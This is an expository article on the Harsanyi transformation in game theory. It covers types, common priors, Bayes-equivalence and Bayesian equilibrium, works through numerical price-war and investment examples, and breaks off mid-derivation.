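# The Harsanyi transformation: how games with incomplete information become games with types, and how robust their predictions are

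## Games before 1967: when players do not know each other's payoffs

The Harsanyi transformation is a method in game theory for analyzing situations in which the participants do not know each other's payoffs or beliefs. The analyst replaces the situation with a game that begins with a lottery. Every player knows the odds, but none sees the whole result. The ordinary tools of game theory apply to this new game. The Hungarian-born economist John Harsanyi (1920–2000) published the method in three parts in 1967 and 1968, and shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics for it with John Nash and Reinhard Selten. Economists now use it routinely to study auctions, insurance, bargaining and other dealings between people who know different things. Much of the later literature is about how far the predictions depend on the beliefs that the analyst built into the lottery.

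Game theory is the study of rational behavior among people whose results depend on each other's choices. In his Nobel lecture, *Games with incomplete information*, Harsanyi dated its beginning as a systematic theory to *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the 1944 book by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Their models included chess and poker, but they also meant the theory to apply to economic and political life.

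### Strategies, payoffs and equilibrium

A game in its simplest form consists of a set of players and, for each player, a set of strategies and a payoff function, which assigns that player a number for every combination of strategies. A strategy is a complete plan that specifies a move for every situation in which the player might have to act, given what the player will know at that point. Myerson (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory*, traces the idea to a remark by the mathematician Émile Borel in 1921 and its full development to von Neumann in 1928. Because a strategy can cover every situation, a player loses nothing by choosing one before play begins, without seeing what the others have chosen. Von Neumann and Morgenstern called the list of players, strategies and payoffs the normal form of the game.

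In this example, two firms sell the same product and must each set a high or a low price. Both have high production costs. Firm 1's profit comes first in each cell of the table.

| | Firm 2: High | Firm 2: Low |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: High** | 6, 6 | 1, 4 |
| **Firm 1: Low** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff given what the others do. If firm 2 sets High, firm 1's best response is High (6 rather than 4); if firm 2 sets Low, it is Low (2 rather than 1). If firm 1 is unsure what firm 2 will do, it compares expected payoffs, weighting each payoff by its probability. If it thinks High and Low are equally likely, its expected payoff is ½ × 6 + ½ × 1 = 3.5 from High and ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3 from Low. The two expected payoffs are equal when firm 2 sets High with probability 1/3, so firm 1 prefers High if the probability is above 1/3 and Low if it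 is below.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others. Both firms setting High is an equilibrium, and so is both setting Low. In a third, each firm randomizes and sets High with probability 1/3. Nash proved in a two-page note, submitted in November 1949, that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize.

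Finding any of these equilibria requires both firms' profits in every cell. Firm 1 can work out its own best responses from its own profits, but it cannot tell what firm 2 will do without knowing firm 2's profits.

One more tool is necessary. The conditional probability of A given B is the probability that both hold, divided by the probability of B. Bayes' rule uses this definition to revise a belief in the light of evidence. Suppose that 40% of firms in a trade have low costs, and that 60% of low-cost firms but only 10% of high-cost firms are building a new plant. Then the probability that a firm has low costs, given that it is building, is

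(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8.

Anyone who hears of the plant should therefore move from 0.4 to 0.8.

### Incomplete and imperfect information

Two kinds of ignorance have confusingly similar names, which go back to von Neumann and Morgenstern. A player has *imperfect* information if some earlier moves are hidden from them, including chance moves such as the deal of the cards. A player has *incomplete* information if they don't fully know the rules of the game, including what the other players want, can do or know. Chess has perfect and complete information. Poker has imperfect but complete information, because players can't see each other's hands but all know the deck, the order of betting and what a win is worth.

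Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, complained that theorists had confined themselves almost entirely to games with complete information, although many real economic, political and military contests have incomplete information. Imperfect information, by contrast, had posed little difficulty. Von Neumann's 1928 model already allowed for it. A poker strategy can specify a bet for each possible hand, and a player who knows the deck can average over the deals, so the calculation is well defined even though it may be enormous.

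With incomplete information, firm 2's costs are already fixed, and firm 1 has no known odds for them as it would for cards dealt from a deck. Myerson describes the difficulty as one of timing. A normal form has to start the game at a moment when all the players have the same information. In poker, that moment comes just before the deal. Two firms that have known their own costs for decades may never have had such a moment, or it may have been so long ago that starting the model there would be absurd.

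Harsanyi listed three sources of incomplete information: players may not know which physical results follow from their strategies, how much some player values those results, or which strategies some player has available. He argued that all three reduce to ignorance of payoff functions. In his example, one side in a military engagement does not know how many firearms the other has. If an enemy strategy means firing a given percentage of its guns, that side does not know how much destruction will follow. If it means firing a given number of guns, that side does not know whether the enemy can carry it out. But an impossible strategy can be analysed as a possible one with a payoff so low that nobody would ever choose it. So one can suppose that everybody knows the full list of strategies and put all the ignorance into the payoffs.

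### The regress of expectations

A player who guesses the others' payoffs must also guess how much they know about his own. In Harsanyi's example of a price war between two firms, neither has precise information about the other's costs and financial resources, so neither can tell what profit its rival would make from a given pair of price and output policies. Each firm has some idea of its rival's position, but doesn't know exactly how much the rival has found out about it.

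In an example with invented numbers, firm 1 has high costs, as in the table, and firm 2 has either high or low costs. If firm 2's costs are low, Low is the better price for it whatever firm 1 does, because it earns 8 rather than 6 against High, and 4 rather than 1 against Low. Neither firm knows whether the other's costs are high or low.

Firm 1 thinks there is a 0.4 probability that firm 2 has low costs. If that probability were above 2/3, firm 1 could choose Low without reasoning further, because firm 2 would set High with probability below 1/3, and Low is the best reply to that. At 0.4, firm 1's best choice depends on what firm 2 would do if its costs were high, which depends on what firm 2 believes about firm 1.

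Suppose firm 1 believes that, whatever firm 2's costs, there is a 0.5 probability that firm 2 has heard a rumor of a new plant and now puts the probability that firm 1 has low costs at 0.8. If firm 2 has heard the rumor, it will certainly set Low. It can set High only if it has high costs and has not heard the rumor, which has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. This is below 1/3, so firm 1 sets Low. Firm 1 makes this choice because of what it believes about firm 2's beliefs, since its beliefs about firm 2's costs have not changed.

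Suppose instead that the doubt lies further back. Firm 1 is sure that firm 2's estimate is 0.4, the same as its own. But firm 1 is also sure that firm 2 sees an even chance that firm 1 has heard such a rumor about firm 2 and holds an estimate of 0.8. A high-cost firm 2 will then follow the calculation in the last paragraph and set Low, and a low-cost firm 2 sets Low anyway. So firm 1 again sets Low, even though both firms may have high costs, both hold the estimate of 0.4, and firm 1 knows that firm 2 holds it. The same reasoning leads firm 1 to set Low if the doubt first appears at the tenth step or the hundredth, with everyone certain of 0.4 up to that point, so a firm cannot safely ignore the later steps. If there is no such doubt at any step, High can be a best response for both high-cost firms, since 0.6 is well above 1/3.

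Harsanyi called these layers expectations and numbered them by order. Player 1's first-order expectation concerns player 2's payoff function, U₂. The second-order expectation concerns player 2's first-order expectation about U₁, the third-order expectation concerns player 2's second-order expectation, and so on without end. He took what he called the Bayesian approach, in which a player assigns subjective probabilities to everything unknown and uses them to maximize expected payoff. The first-order expectation is then a probability distribution over the payoff functions player 2 might have. The second-order expectation is a distribution over such distributions, and for any *k* above 1, the *k*th-order expectation is a distribution over player 2's possible (*k* − 1)th-order expectations.

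In the example, where costs are either high or low, a first-order expectation is a single probability, such as 0.4. A second-order expectation is a probability distribution over the rival's possible first-order expectations, which can be any number between 0 and 1. A third-order expectation is a probability distribution over the rival's possible second-order expectations.

The number of expectations each player must form grows with the number of players. If *n* players each know at least their own payoffs, every player needs *n* − 1 first-order expectations, one for each of the others. Each of those others also has *n* − 1 first-order expectations, so every player needs (*n* − 1)² second-order expectations and, in general, (*n* − 1)*ᵏ* at order *k*. In a five-player game, each player needs 4 expectations at the first order, 16 at the second, 64 at the third, and 1,024 at the fifth. Players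 who are unsure even of their own payoffs must form further sequences of expectations.

There was also a technical worry about whether probability distributions over spaces of functions, and over other distributions, make mathematical sense. Harsanyi credited the mathematician Robert Aumann with showing, in work from the early 1960s, that this problem could be overcome. Theorists began constructing the complete infinite hierarchies only in 1979. Harsanyi still thought that such a model, even when properly defined, would be too complicated and cumbersome to use.

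### Attempts before 1967

Theorists had noticed the gap well before Harsanyi filled it. Myerson points to a 1948 review of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book in which the economist Richard Stone described a sale with two possible buyers. One buyer valued the object more, while the other knew much more about the prices of similar objects. A modern economist would see this as a problem about information. Stone followed the book and asked which coalitions the three people would form, so his analysis left out the difference in knowledge. If people choose their partners before they learn anything and then act as a perfectly coordinated group, nobody has any reason to mislead anyone.

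Adams and Luce (1956) made the most direct early attempt at the problem in *The Determination of Subjective Characteristic Functions in Games with Misperceived Payoff Functions*. They called it highly unrealistic to assume that each player correctly perceives the others' payoffs, and instead allowed these perceptions to be wrong. From each player's perceptions they derived a subjective version of the "characteristic function", which von Neumann and Morgenstern used to measure the strength of every possible coalition. They also sketched the beginnings of an equilibrium theory, but said that two strong assumptions severely limited its value. Perceptions of payoffs are also only the first layer of the regress. In the price war above, firm 1 could perceive firm 2's costs correctly and still be wrong about what firm 2 expected of firm 1.

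A year later R. Duncan Luce, one of the two, returned to the question with Howard Raiffa in *Games and Decisions*. The book was the basic primer in the subject for at least two decades, according to a retrospective in *This Week's Citation Classic*. Luce and Raiffa saw that the normal form hides questions of information, because players fix their strategies for the whole game before they learn anything private. They therefore tried redefining a game so that players could have beliefs about the strategic situation instead of knowledge. Giocoli (2008), in *Three alternative (?) stories on the late 20th-century rise of game theory*, judges that their complicated technique "led nowhere".

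Harsanyi came to the problem through bargaining. Nash's 1950 bargaining theory predicts an agreement from the two parties' utilities, so it matters a good deal whether the parties know them. *Bargaining in Ignorance of the Opponents' Utility Function* (Harsanyi 1957), a discussion paper for the Cowles Foundation at Yale, took up the case where they do not. The *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published a version in 1962. The paper marks a change in his interests. According to *The Homeless Observer* (Fontaine 2010), Harsanyi worried in the 1950s about how a social scientist can find out what people want, but by the mid-1960s he was asking what those people know about one another. When he set out the infinite regress in 1967, he cited the opening pages of the 1962 article for it.

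Theorists did solve some individual problems. In 1961 William Vickrey published an analysis of auctions, a standard case of incomplete information because bidders usually know what the object is worth to them but not to their rivals. His analysis remained isolated, however. Myerson suggests that it made leading theorists uncomfortable because it fit poorly with the theory of competitive markets, and that this may be why it appeared in a specialized finance journal. Without a common framework, nobody could easily apply a result about bidders to insurers or arms negotiators.

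Harsanyi blamed the slow progress on the regress. His explanation is convincing but incomplete, because the research habits of the time also contributed. The encyclopedia entry *Harsanyi, John Charles* describes the 1950s as a decade in which cooperative games, where players can make binding agreements, dominated research. The effect is visible in Stone's review and in the paper by Adams and Luce, which both turned a question about what individuals know into one about the strength of coalitions. Nash's equilibrium kept attention on individual decisions, where private information matters, but it required everyone to know the payoff functions.

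In 1967, Harsanyi wrote carefully that games with incomplete information give rise "or at least appear to give rise" to an infinite regress of expectations. By then he had found that an analyst could avoid writing out this sequence by gathering everything a player privately knows, including beliefs, into a single variable called the player's type.

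## Harsanyi's construction of 1967: types and a common prior

Harsanyi read a first version of the solution at a game theory conference in Princeton in April 1965. He revised it over the next two years with help from Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Reinhard Selten, and *Management Science* published Part I in November 1967. Part I contains definitions and two postulates but no theorems. Its achievement is to compress an endless sequence of expectations into a list that an analyst can write down.

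### Putting all the ignorance into payoffs

A payoff combines two things. The outcome function, Y, gives the physical result of each combination of strategies, and player i's utility function, Xᵢ, gives the value of each result to that player. The payoff function Uᵢ applies one after the other:

Uᵢ(s₁, …, sₙ) = Xᵢ(Y(s₁, …, sₙ)).

Here sᵢ is player i's strategy and n is the number of players. Anyone who does not know Y or Xᵢ does not know Uᵢ either, so Harsanyi could treat ignorance of results and ignorance of utilities as ignorance of payoffs. Utilities can be in doubt even if the results are sums of money and everyone knows that everyone wants more, because the players may not know how much risk one of them would accept for the chance of a larger sum.

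The device of the very low payoff does the same for ignorance of strategies. Suppose that firm 2 in the price war may have signed a contract that forbids it to set a low price, and that firm 1 does not know whether it has. Without the contract firm 2 has two strategies, and with it only one. Harsanyi's device keeps Low on firm 2's list in both cases and changes the profits. For a high-cost firm 2 they might look like this:

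| Prices | Firm 2's profit without the contract | Firm 2's profit with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 2 High, firm 1 High | 6 | 6 |
| Firm 2 High, firm 1 Low | 1 | 1 |
| Firm 2 Low, firm 1 High | 4 | −1,000 |
| Firm 2 Low, firm 1 Low | 2 | −1,000 |

If firm 2 has signed, it will never set Low, because it would lose 1,000 by doing so. To apply the device generally, the analyst lists every strategy that each player actually has or that anyone thinks the player might have.

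Doubts about what a rival knows can be treated the same way. If firm 1 doesn't know whether firm 2 will hear about a dock strike before setting its price, then firm 1 doesn't know whether firm 2 can use the strategy "Low if there is a strike, High if there isn't". The analyst can express this doubt about an available strategy as a doubt about payoffs.

The device works only if everyone is sure that nobody will choose the disastrous strategy. Stuart and Hu (2002), in *An epistemic analysis of the Harsanyi transformation*, argue that it appears to require rational players, and perhaps also common belief in rationality. Common belief means that all players believe that all are rational, all believe that all believe this, and so on. They show that without it, conclusions about the game with uncertain strategies may not hold when that game is converted into one with uncertain payoffs.

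The contract illustrates why. If firm 1 sees a 5% chance that firm 2 will act foolishly, it has to consider what it would earn if firm 2 set Low despite the contract. The analyst made up that payoff for an outcome that could not happen. Equilibrium analysis loses little, since it assumes best responses anyway. The loss matters more to theorists who study irrational players or players who doubt one another's rationality. Stuart and Hu show that, for these theorists, a model that Aumann and Adam Brandenburger published in 1995 can preserve the conclusions.

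### What goes into a type

A payoff function contains parameters, such as a firm's costs or cash reserves. Harsanyi sorted these by who knows them. Parameters that everyone knows are part of the rules of the game. The vector a₀ contains those that nobody knows, such as next year's demand. The vector aᵢ contains those that player i knows but some other player doesn't. These can include facts about other players' payoffs, for instance if firm 2 has seen firm 1's accounts.

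Since no player can base a choice on the vector a₀, each player replaces payoffs with their expected values, averaging over a₀ with that player's own probabilities. This removes a₀ from the model. If a firm would earn 10 in a good year and 2 in a bad one, and thinks the two equally likely, its payoff in the model is 6.

Beliefs are harder to handle because they are the source of the regress. Player i has a probability distribution over everything that i doesn't know, including the other players' beliefs, and the others may not know this distribution. Harsanyi treated it like the payoff function, writing it as a function Rᵢ whose mathematical form everyone knows, with some parameters bᵢ that only player i is sure to know. In the price war, b₂ could be the probability that firm 2 assigns to firm 1 having low costs. Everyone might know that this probability is either 0.4 or 0.8, while only firm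 2 knows which.

Joining the two vectors gives cᵢ = (aᵢ, bᵢ), and each possible value of cᵢ is a type of player i. Harsanyi called cᵢ both an information vector, because it contains everything that player i knows and the others may not, and an attribute vector, because it describes what sort of person or firm player i is. In the lecture slides *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, Battigalli (2023) sums up a type as a player's "tastes and thoughts".

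The price war with the rumor shows why a type must include beliefs. Firm 2 has high or low costs, and it assigns probability 0.8 or 0.4 to firm 1 having low costs, depending on whether it has heard the rumor. Firm 2 therefore has two payoff types but four types. A high-cost firm 1, with the beliefs described earlier, assigns probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to each of the two high-cost types of firm 2 and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to each of the two low-cost types.

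This description still contains the regress, but nobody has to write it out. Firm 1's belief concerns the types of firm 2, and each of those types includes a belief about the types of firm 1. Firm 1 assigns probability 0.2 to each of firm 2's two low-cost types, so its first-order expectation is 0.4. For the second order, one replaces each type of firm 2 with that type's own estimate, which firm 1 considers equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.4. For the third order, one replaces each type of firm 2 with its second-order expectation. Battigalli expresses this procedure as a recursive formula for the beliefs of every order. Part I does not prove the converse, that every conceivable sequence of expectations fits into some list of types.

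In many applications, a player's private payoff information also determines the player's beliefs, so types and payoff types coincide. Battigalli calls such games "simple" and remarks that in economic models it is often unclear whether a type represents only private information or also beliefs that go beyond it. The distinction can change a prediction. In the price war, firm 1 sets Low because of the two extra types of firm 2.

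### The original game and the transformed game

With types in hand, Harsanyi could write the original game as a list:

G = {S₁, …, Sₙ; C₁, …, Cₙ; V₁, …, Vₙ; R₁, …, Rₙ}.

Player i has a set of strategies Sᵢ and a set of possible types Cᵢ. The function Vᵢ gives player i's payoff for every combination of all players' strategies and types, since a player's payoff can depend on what the others privately know. The belief Rᵢ(c₋ᵢ | cᵢ) is the probability that player i, when of type cᵢ, assigns to the combination c₋ᵢ of the other players' types.

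The transformed game differs only at the end of the list:

G* = {S₁, …, Sₙ; C₁, …, Cₙ; V₁, …, Vₙ; R*}.

The common prior, R*, is a single probability distribution over type profiles, each of which lists one type for every player. Chance draws a profile from R*, each player learns only their own type, and then all choose their strategies. Because every player knows R*, the game has complete information. The players' ignorance of one another's types is imperfect information, like a poker player's ignorance of the other hands. Harsanyi called this kind of game a Bayesian game.

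In Harsanyi's example of a price war, chance makes four moves before the firms act. Two determine the firms' costs and financial resources, and the other two determine how much each firm learns about its rival. Both firms know the joint distribution of all four moves, but each sees only the outcomes that determine its own costs, resources and information.

With the invented numbers, a suitable lottery gives firm 1 low costs with probability 0.7 and firm 2 low costs with probability 0.4, independently. The rumor then reaches firm 2 with probability 6/7 if firm 1 really has low costs and with probability 1/2 if it doesn't. Multiplying these out gives the common prior:

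| | Firm 2: high costs, rumor | Firm 2: high costs, no rumor | Firm 2: low costs, rumor | Firm 2: low costs, no rumor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1: high costs** | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| **Firm 1: low costs** | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

One table like this determines beliefs of all orders. Gul (1997), in *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists*, gives the example of a die rolled in another room while two gamblers may bet on High (4 or more) or Low. Gambler 1 learns whether the number is odd or even, and gambler 2 learns whether it is prime (2, 3 or 5). Suppose the number is 2. Gambler 1 learns that it is even, so 2, 4 and 6 are equally likely and High has a probability of 2/3. Of these numbers, only 2 is prime. Gambler 1 therefore believes there is a 1/3 chance that gambler 2 has learned "prime" and assigns High a probability of 1/3, and a 2/3 chance that gambler 2 has learned "not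 prime" and assigns High a probability of 2/3. Higher-order beliefs follow in the same way from the six equally likely numbers and the rule about who learns what.

### When the two games are equivalent

The replacement is legitimate only if it leaves everyone's beliefs alone. A player in the transformed game knows their own type and R*, and works out the probabilities of the others' types by conditioning:

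R*(c₋ᵢ | cᵢ) = R*(cᵢ, c₋ᵢ) / R*(cᵢ),

where R*(cᵢ) is the total probability of all profiles in which player i has type cᵢ. Harsanyi called the two games Bayes-equivalent if they have the same strategies, types and payoff functions and if, for every player and every type,

Rᵢ(c₋ᵢ | cᵢ) = R*(c₋ᵢ | cᵢ).

The price war passes this test. The probabilities in the row for a high-cost firm 1 sum to 0.30, and dividing each by that total gives 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, as in the original game. A high-cost firm 2 that has heard the rumor divides 0.36 by 0.36 + 0.09 and gets 0.8. Without the rumor, it divides 0.06 by 0.06 + 0.09 and gets 0.4. The low-cost types of firm 2 arrive at the same two estimates.

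For a common prior to exist, a low-cost firm 1 must assign probability 6/7 to firm 2 having heard the rumor. If it assigned probability 1/2, as a high-cost firm 1 does, there would be no common prior, because a rumor that is equally likely whether true or false gives firm 2 no reason to change its estimate. Harsanyi deferred such cases to *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III*, where he also argued that a common prior is essentially unique when one exists.

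Under Harsanyi's first postulate, two games that are Bayes-equivalent for a player are completely equivalent for that player, who should follow the same decision rule in both. Harsanyi derived this from the Bayesian approach. The games differ only in whether a probability such as 0.3 is the player's own estimate or a known chance, and a Bayesian player treats the two alike. Someone who thinks a bet on a lottery with known odds and a bet on a rival's costs are equally likely to win, but still prefers the lottery, is not Bayesian in this sense, so the postulate does not cover them.

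The words "for that player" restrict the postulate, because Harsanyi wrote the whole list G from the viewpoint of one player, j. When he assumed that all players know the form of the functions Vᵢ and Rᵢ, he meant that j believes they know it. Firm 1 may describe the price war with four types of firm 2, while firm 2 will use fewer types if it has heard no rumor and never imagines that firm 1 suspects it of having heard one. Each firm then has its own transformed game, which the postulate lets it use. The postulate does not guarantee that the two games agree or that firm 1's prediction of firm 2 is right.

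Harsanyi found this sufficient for his purpose because j's choice depends only on the functions that j has in mind. An economist who wants to predict what both firms will do also needs them to have the same list in mind. Teachers now usually assume this from the start. Battigalli, for instance, assumes informally that the description of the game is true and that the players commonly believe it.

### An investment game

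A smaller example, also with invented numbers, makes it possible to follow every belief. Two people must decide, separately and at the same time, whether to invest in a joint project. Each is either willing (type 1) or unwilling (type 2), and each knows only their own type. The payoffs to an investor depend on the investor's type and on what the other person does:

| | The other invests | The other does not |
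|---|---|---|
| **A willing player invests** | 1 | −1.5 |
| **An unwilling player invests** | −1 | −1 |
| **Either type does not invest** | 0 | 0 |

Chance draws the two types from a common prior. In the notation that Harsanyi used for his own two-type examples, rₖₘ is the probability that player 1 has type k and player 2 has type m:

| | Player 2 willing | Player 2 unwilling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
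| **Player 1 willing** | r₁₁ = 0.4 | r₁₂ = 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **Player 1 unwilling** | r₂₁ = 0.2 | r₂₂ = 0.3 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

Player 1 knows which row chance has drawn, and divides each entry in it by the row's total. Player 2 does the same with a column. This gives all the conditional beliefs:

| Type | Probability that the other is willing | Probability that the other is unwilling |
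|---|---|---|
| **Player 1, willing** | 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2 |
| **Player 1, unwilling** | 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 |
| **Player 2, willing** | 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3 | 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3 |
| **Player 2, unwilling** | 0.1 / 0.4 = 1/4 | 0.3 / 0.4 = 3/4 |

The players here tend to be either both willing or both unwilling, perhaps because they have read similar news about the project. A willing player is therefore more confident than an unwilling one that the other player is willing. If their types were drawn independently, player 1's belief about player 2 would be the same whether or not player 1 was willing.

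Beliefs about beliefs need no further assumptions. A willing player 1 believes with probability 0.8 that player 2 is willing and therefore assigns probability 2/3 to player 1 being willing. With probability 0.2, player 1 believes that player 2 is unwilling and assigns probability 1/4 instead. These second-order beliefs matter for the decision because investing is worthwhile for a willing player only if the other is likely enough to invest too.

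In practice, the analyst starts with the players' beliefs and looks for a prior that reproduces them. Two real investors come to the decision with the beliefs in the last table, and no lottery has taken place. The analyst finds that the prior has entries 0.4, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and studies the transformed game in place of the original.

### Three readings of the lottery

Harsanyi gave three models of the common prior to explain what it describes if no lottery took place. The models do not differ in everyone's information or in the probability of any event. He thought them essentially equivalent, but each has some feature that nobody would accept as a literal description.

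In the random-vector model, which is the transformed game G* defined above, the two investors are present from the beginning and chance then assigns each of them a type. The model unrealistically assumes that every player exists for some time, however short, without knowing their own type. This is the timing difficulty that Myerson described. The assumption does little harm as long as the players choose their actions after learning their types, but it becomes awkward if the analyst treats them as choosing a complete plan beforehand.

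In the prior-lottery model, chance selects the players themselves from populations of candidates with different attributes, one population for each role. Because types may be correlated, as willingness is in the investment game, chance must pick the whole pair together. Harsanyi thought this the best picture of how such situations arise. For example, a history of business decisions and accidents has put two particular firms into the same market. R* describes that history as it would look to a "properly informed observer", who knows everything the players know in common and nothing that any of them knows privately. The model is formally defective because the rules of game theory require a fixed set of players before any move takes place, so a game cannot begin by choosing its players.

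Selten suggested the posterior-lottery model to Harsanyi in private communication. In it, every type is a separate player. If player i has kᵢ possible types, then kᵢ people share the role of player i, and the number of players rises from n to

K = k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ.

In the Selten game, which Harsanyi wrote as G**, the investment game becomes a game among four people, with a willing and an unwilling candidate for each of the two player roles. All four choose whether to invest. Chance then selects one candidate for each role according to R*. The two selected players receive the payoffs from their choices, and the other two get nothing. Every player always knows their own type, but K − n of the players are fictitious.

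Chance selects the willing candidate for player 1 with probability 0.5, and a candidate who is not selected receives zero, so the willing candidate's expected payoff is half of what a willing player 1 would expect in the transformed game. Halving all of a player's payoffs does not change which option is best, so the candidate makes the same choice. An analyst can remove the discrepancy by dividing each active player's payoff by the probability of selection. Harsanyi also considered the late timing of the lottery inessential, because the candidates could choose after hearing that chance had selected them, provided they learned nothing about who was selected for the other roles. The distinguishing feature of the Selten game is that it counts the inactive candidates as players.

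The analyst has to include types that no player actually has, and Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) explain why in *Bayesian Games*, a set of lecture notes. Players know their own types and don't need to decide what they would do as another type. But a willing player 1 does not know player 2's type, and has to form a belief about what an unwilling player 2 would do. In general, that depends on what player 2 expects from an unwilling player 1. So the behavior of a type that player 1 knows to be absent can affect what player 1 should do. Osborne and Rubinstein define equilibrium directly through the players' types, with one decision-maker for each pair of player and type, which is in effect Selten's version.

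Harsanyi credited Selten with the observation that the Selten game can be used even without a common prior, since each of the K players can have separate beliefs about the others. With two original players, the Selten game is also a polymatrix game, in which every payoff is a weighted sum of payoffs from separate two-person games. For example, the willing candidate for player 1 faces the willing candidate for player 2 with probability 0.8 and the unwilling one with probability 0.2, so this candidate's expected payoff, given selection, combines the payoffs from two such games with those weights. Howson and Rosenthal (1974), in *Bayesian Equilibria of Finite Two-Person Games with Incomplete Information*, used a Selten model to show that methods developed for polymatrix games can also find the equilibria of two-person games with incomplete information.

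Later economists have mostly kept the random-vector model but stopped taking it literally. Battigalli calls the initial draw "only a metaphor": equilibrium analysis can proceed as if the players began in equal ignorance and then learned their types, but nobody claims that they did. The same mathematics also describes a card game, where chance really does move first and the players really are in the same position beforehand. Battigalli warns that the two cases differ in important ways. It makes sense to ask what a card player would want before the deal, but asking what the two firms would want before learning their costs refers to a moment that the analyst made up.

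### Strategies as functions from types to actions

Once types are random, a full strategy for the transformed game has to specify an action for every type that the player might turn out to have. Harsanyi called this a normalized strategy. Mathematically it is a function from the player's set of types to the set of ordinary strategies. Each investor has two types and two actions, and therefore four such functions if they do not randomize:

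| Strategy | If willing | If unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| **Always invest** | Invest | Invest |
| **Invest only if willing** | Invest | Don't invest |
| **Invest only if unwilling** | Don't invest | Invest |
| **Never invest** | Don't invest | Don't invest |

Each player has four strategies, so there are sixteen combinations. The number of strategies rises quickly with the number of types. Firm 2 in the price war has two prices and four types, so it alone has 2⁴ = 16 strategies.

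Osborne and Rubinstein find it odd to treat a strategy that assigns an action to each of a player's types as a plan of action, because a willing investor never has to decide what to do if unwilling. That interpretation fits if players commit themselves before learning their types. Otherwise, Osborne and Rubinstein suggest treating the strategy as what the other players believe about this player. Player 2's strategy then describes how player 1 expects player 2 to behave in either case, although player 2 is only in one of them.

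For any combination of these strategies, one can calculate a player's expected payoff at two different moments. Suppose that player 1 invests only if willing and player 2 invests only if unwilling. A willing player 1 then expects

0.8 × (−1.5) + 0.2 × 1 = −1,

because player 2 is probably willing and so stays out. An unwilling player 1 stays out and gets 0. These are interim payoffs, which use the conditional beliefs of each type. The ex ante payoff averages them over player 1's own types, and comes to 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0 = −0.5.

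If the analyst keeps only the strategies and the ex ante payoffs, the types disappear and an ordinary normal form remains, which for the investment game is a four-by-four table. Harsanyi was wary of relying on it, since players know their types when they choose and so care about interim payoffs. His second postulate therefore states that a solution can be defined from a table of interim payoffs together with the types and the prior, a description he called the semi-normal form. Part I left open what a solution should be. Harsanyi answered this in 1968, in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II*, by proving that the Nash equilibria of the transformed game correspond to Bayesian equilibria of the original.

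## The theorem of 1968: which equilibria carry back

Solving the transformed game helps only if the solution also applies to the original game. This isn't obvious, because players evaluate their strategies at different moments in the two games. In the transformed game, each player's full strategy in a Nash equilibrium maximizes that player's ex ante payoff, given the other players' strategies. In the original game, two firms that already know their costs care only about their interim payoffs. A Bayesian equilibrium therefore requires each type of each player to choose a best response, given that type's beliefs and the other players' strategies.

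Harsanyi proved in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by “Bayesian” Players Part II* that every Nash equilibrium of the transformed game gives a Bayesian equilibrium of the original game, and vice versa. The only exception concerns types that have probability zero.

### The proof for finitely many types

Let sᵢ* be player i's full strategy, so that type cᵢ takes the action sᵢ*(cᵢ), and let s* be the list of everyone's strategies. The interim payoff of type cᵢ is

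Zᵢ(s* | cᵢ) = Σ R*(c₋ᵢ | cᵢ) × Vᵢ(s₁*(c₁), …, sₙ*(cₙ); c),

where the sum runs over all combinations c₋ᵢ of the other players' types. The probability of a whole profile is R*(cᵢ) × R*(c₋ᵢ | cᵢ), so player i's ex ante payoff is

Wᵢ(s*) = Σ R*(cᵢ) × Zᵢ(s* | cᵢ),

where the sum now runs over player i's own types.

With the other players' strategies fixed, each term depends on the action of only one of player i's types, and player i's choices don't affect the weights R*(cᵢ). For example, what player 1 would do if unwilling doesn't affect the payoff of a willing player 1. So player i can choose the action in each term separately.

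If every type chooses a best response, no term in the sum can be larger, so the full strategy maximizes the ex ante payoff. Conversely, suppose a strategy maximizes the ex ante payoff, but a type with probability 0.2 could gain 3 by switching to another action. Switching that action alone would raise the ex ante payoff by 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, so it could not have been at its maximum. Every type with positive probability must therefore be choosing a best response.

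Bayes-equivalence completes the proof by making the conditional probabilities R*(c₋ᵢ | cᵢ) equal to the beliefs Rᵢ(c₋ᵢ | cᵢ) that the players hold in the original game. An action is therefore a best response for a type in one game exactly when it is a best response for that type in the other.

The first half of the argument does not depend on how likely each type is. *Bayesian Games* (Manea 2016), a set of MIT lecture slides, notes that if every type of a player chooses a best response, the player also maximizes the ex ante payoff for any probabilities over those types. A willing investor therefore doesn't need to know how likely they were to be willing.

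The proof depends on players maximizing expected payoffs. Peck, in lecture notes also called *Bayesian Games*, likewise states that players can equivalently choose a full strategy before learning their types if von Neumann–Morgenstern utility represents their preferences. An investor who disliked a wide gap between the payoffs of their own types might choose a cautious strategy beforehand and want to abandon it on learning that they were willing, because their ex ante payoff would not be a sum of separate terms.

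### Solving the investment game

In the investment game, an unwilling player loses 1 by investing, whatever the other does, and gets 0 by staying out. So the unwilling types stay out in every equilibrium. A willing player who thinks the other will invest with probability p expects

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1.5) = 2.5p − 1.5

from investing. This is at least zero if p is at least 0.6.

Let x be the probability that a willing player 1 invests and y the probability that a willing player 2 does. A willing player 1 thinks that player 2 is willing with probability 0.8, and so expects player 2 to invest with probability 0.8y. A willing player 2 expects player 1 to invest with probability (2/3)x. Their interim payoffs from investing are therefore

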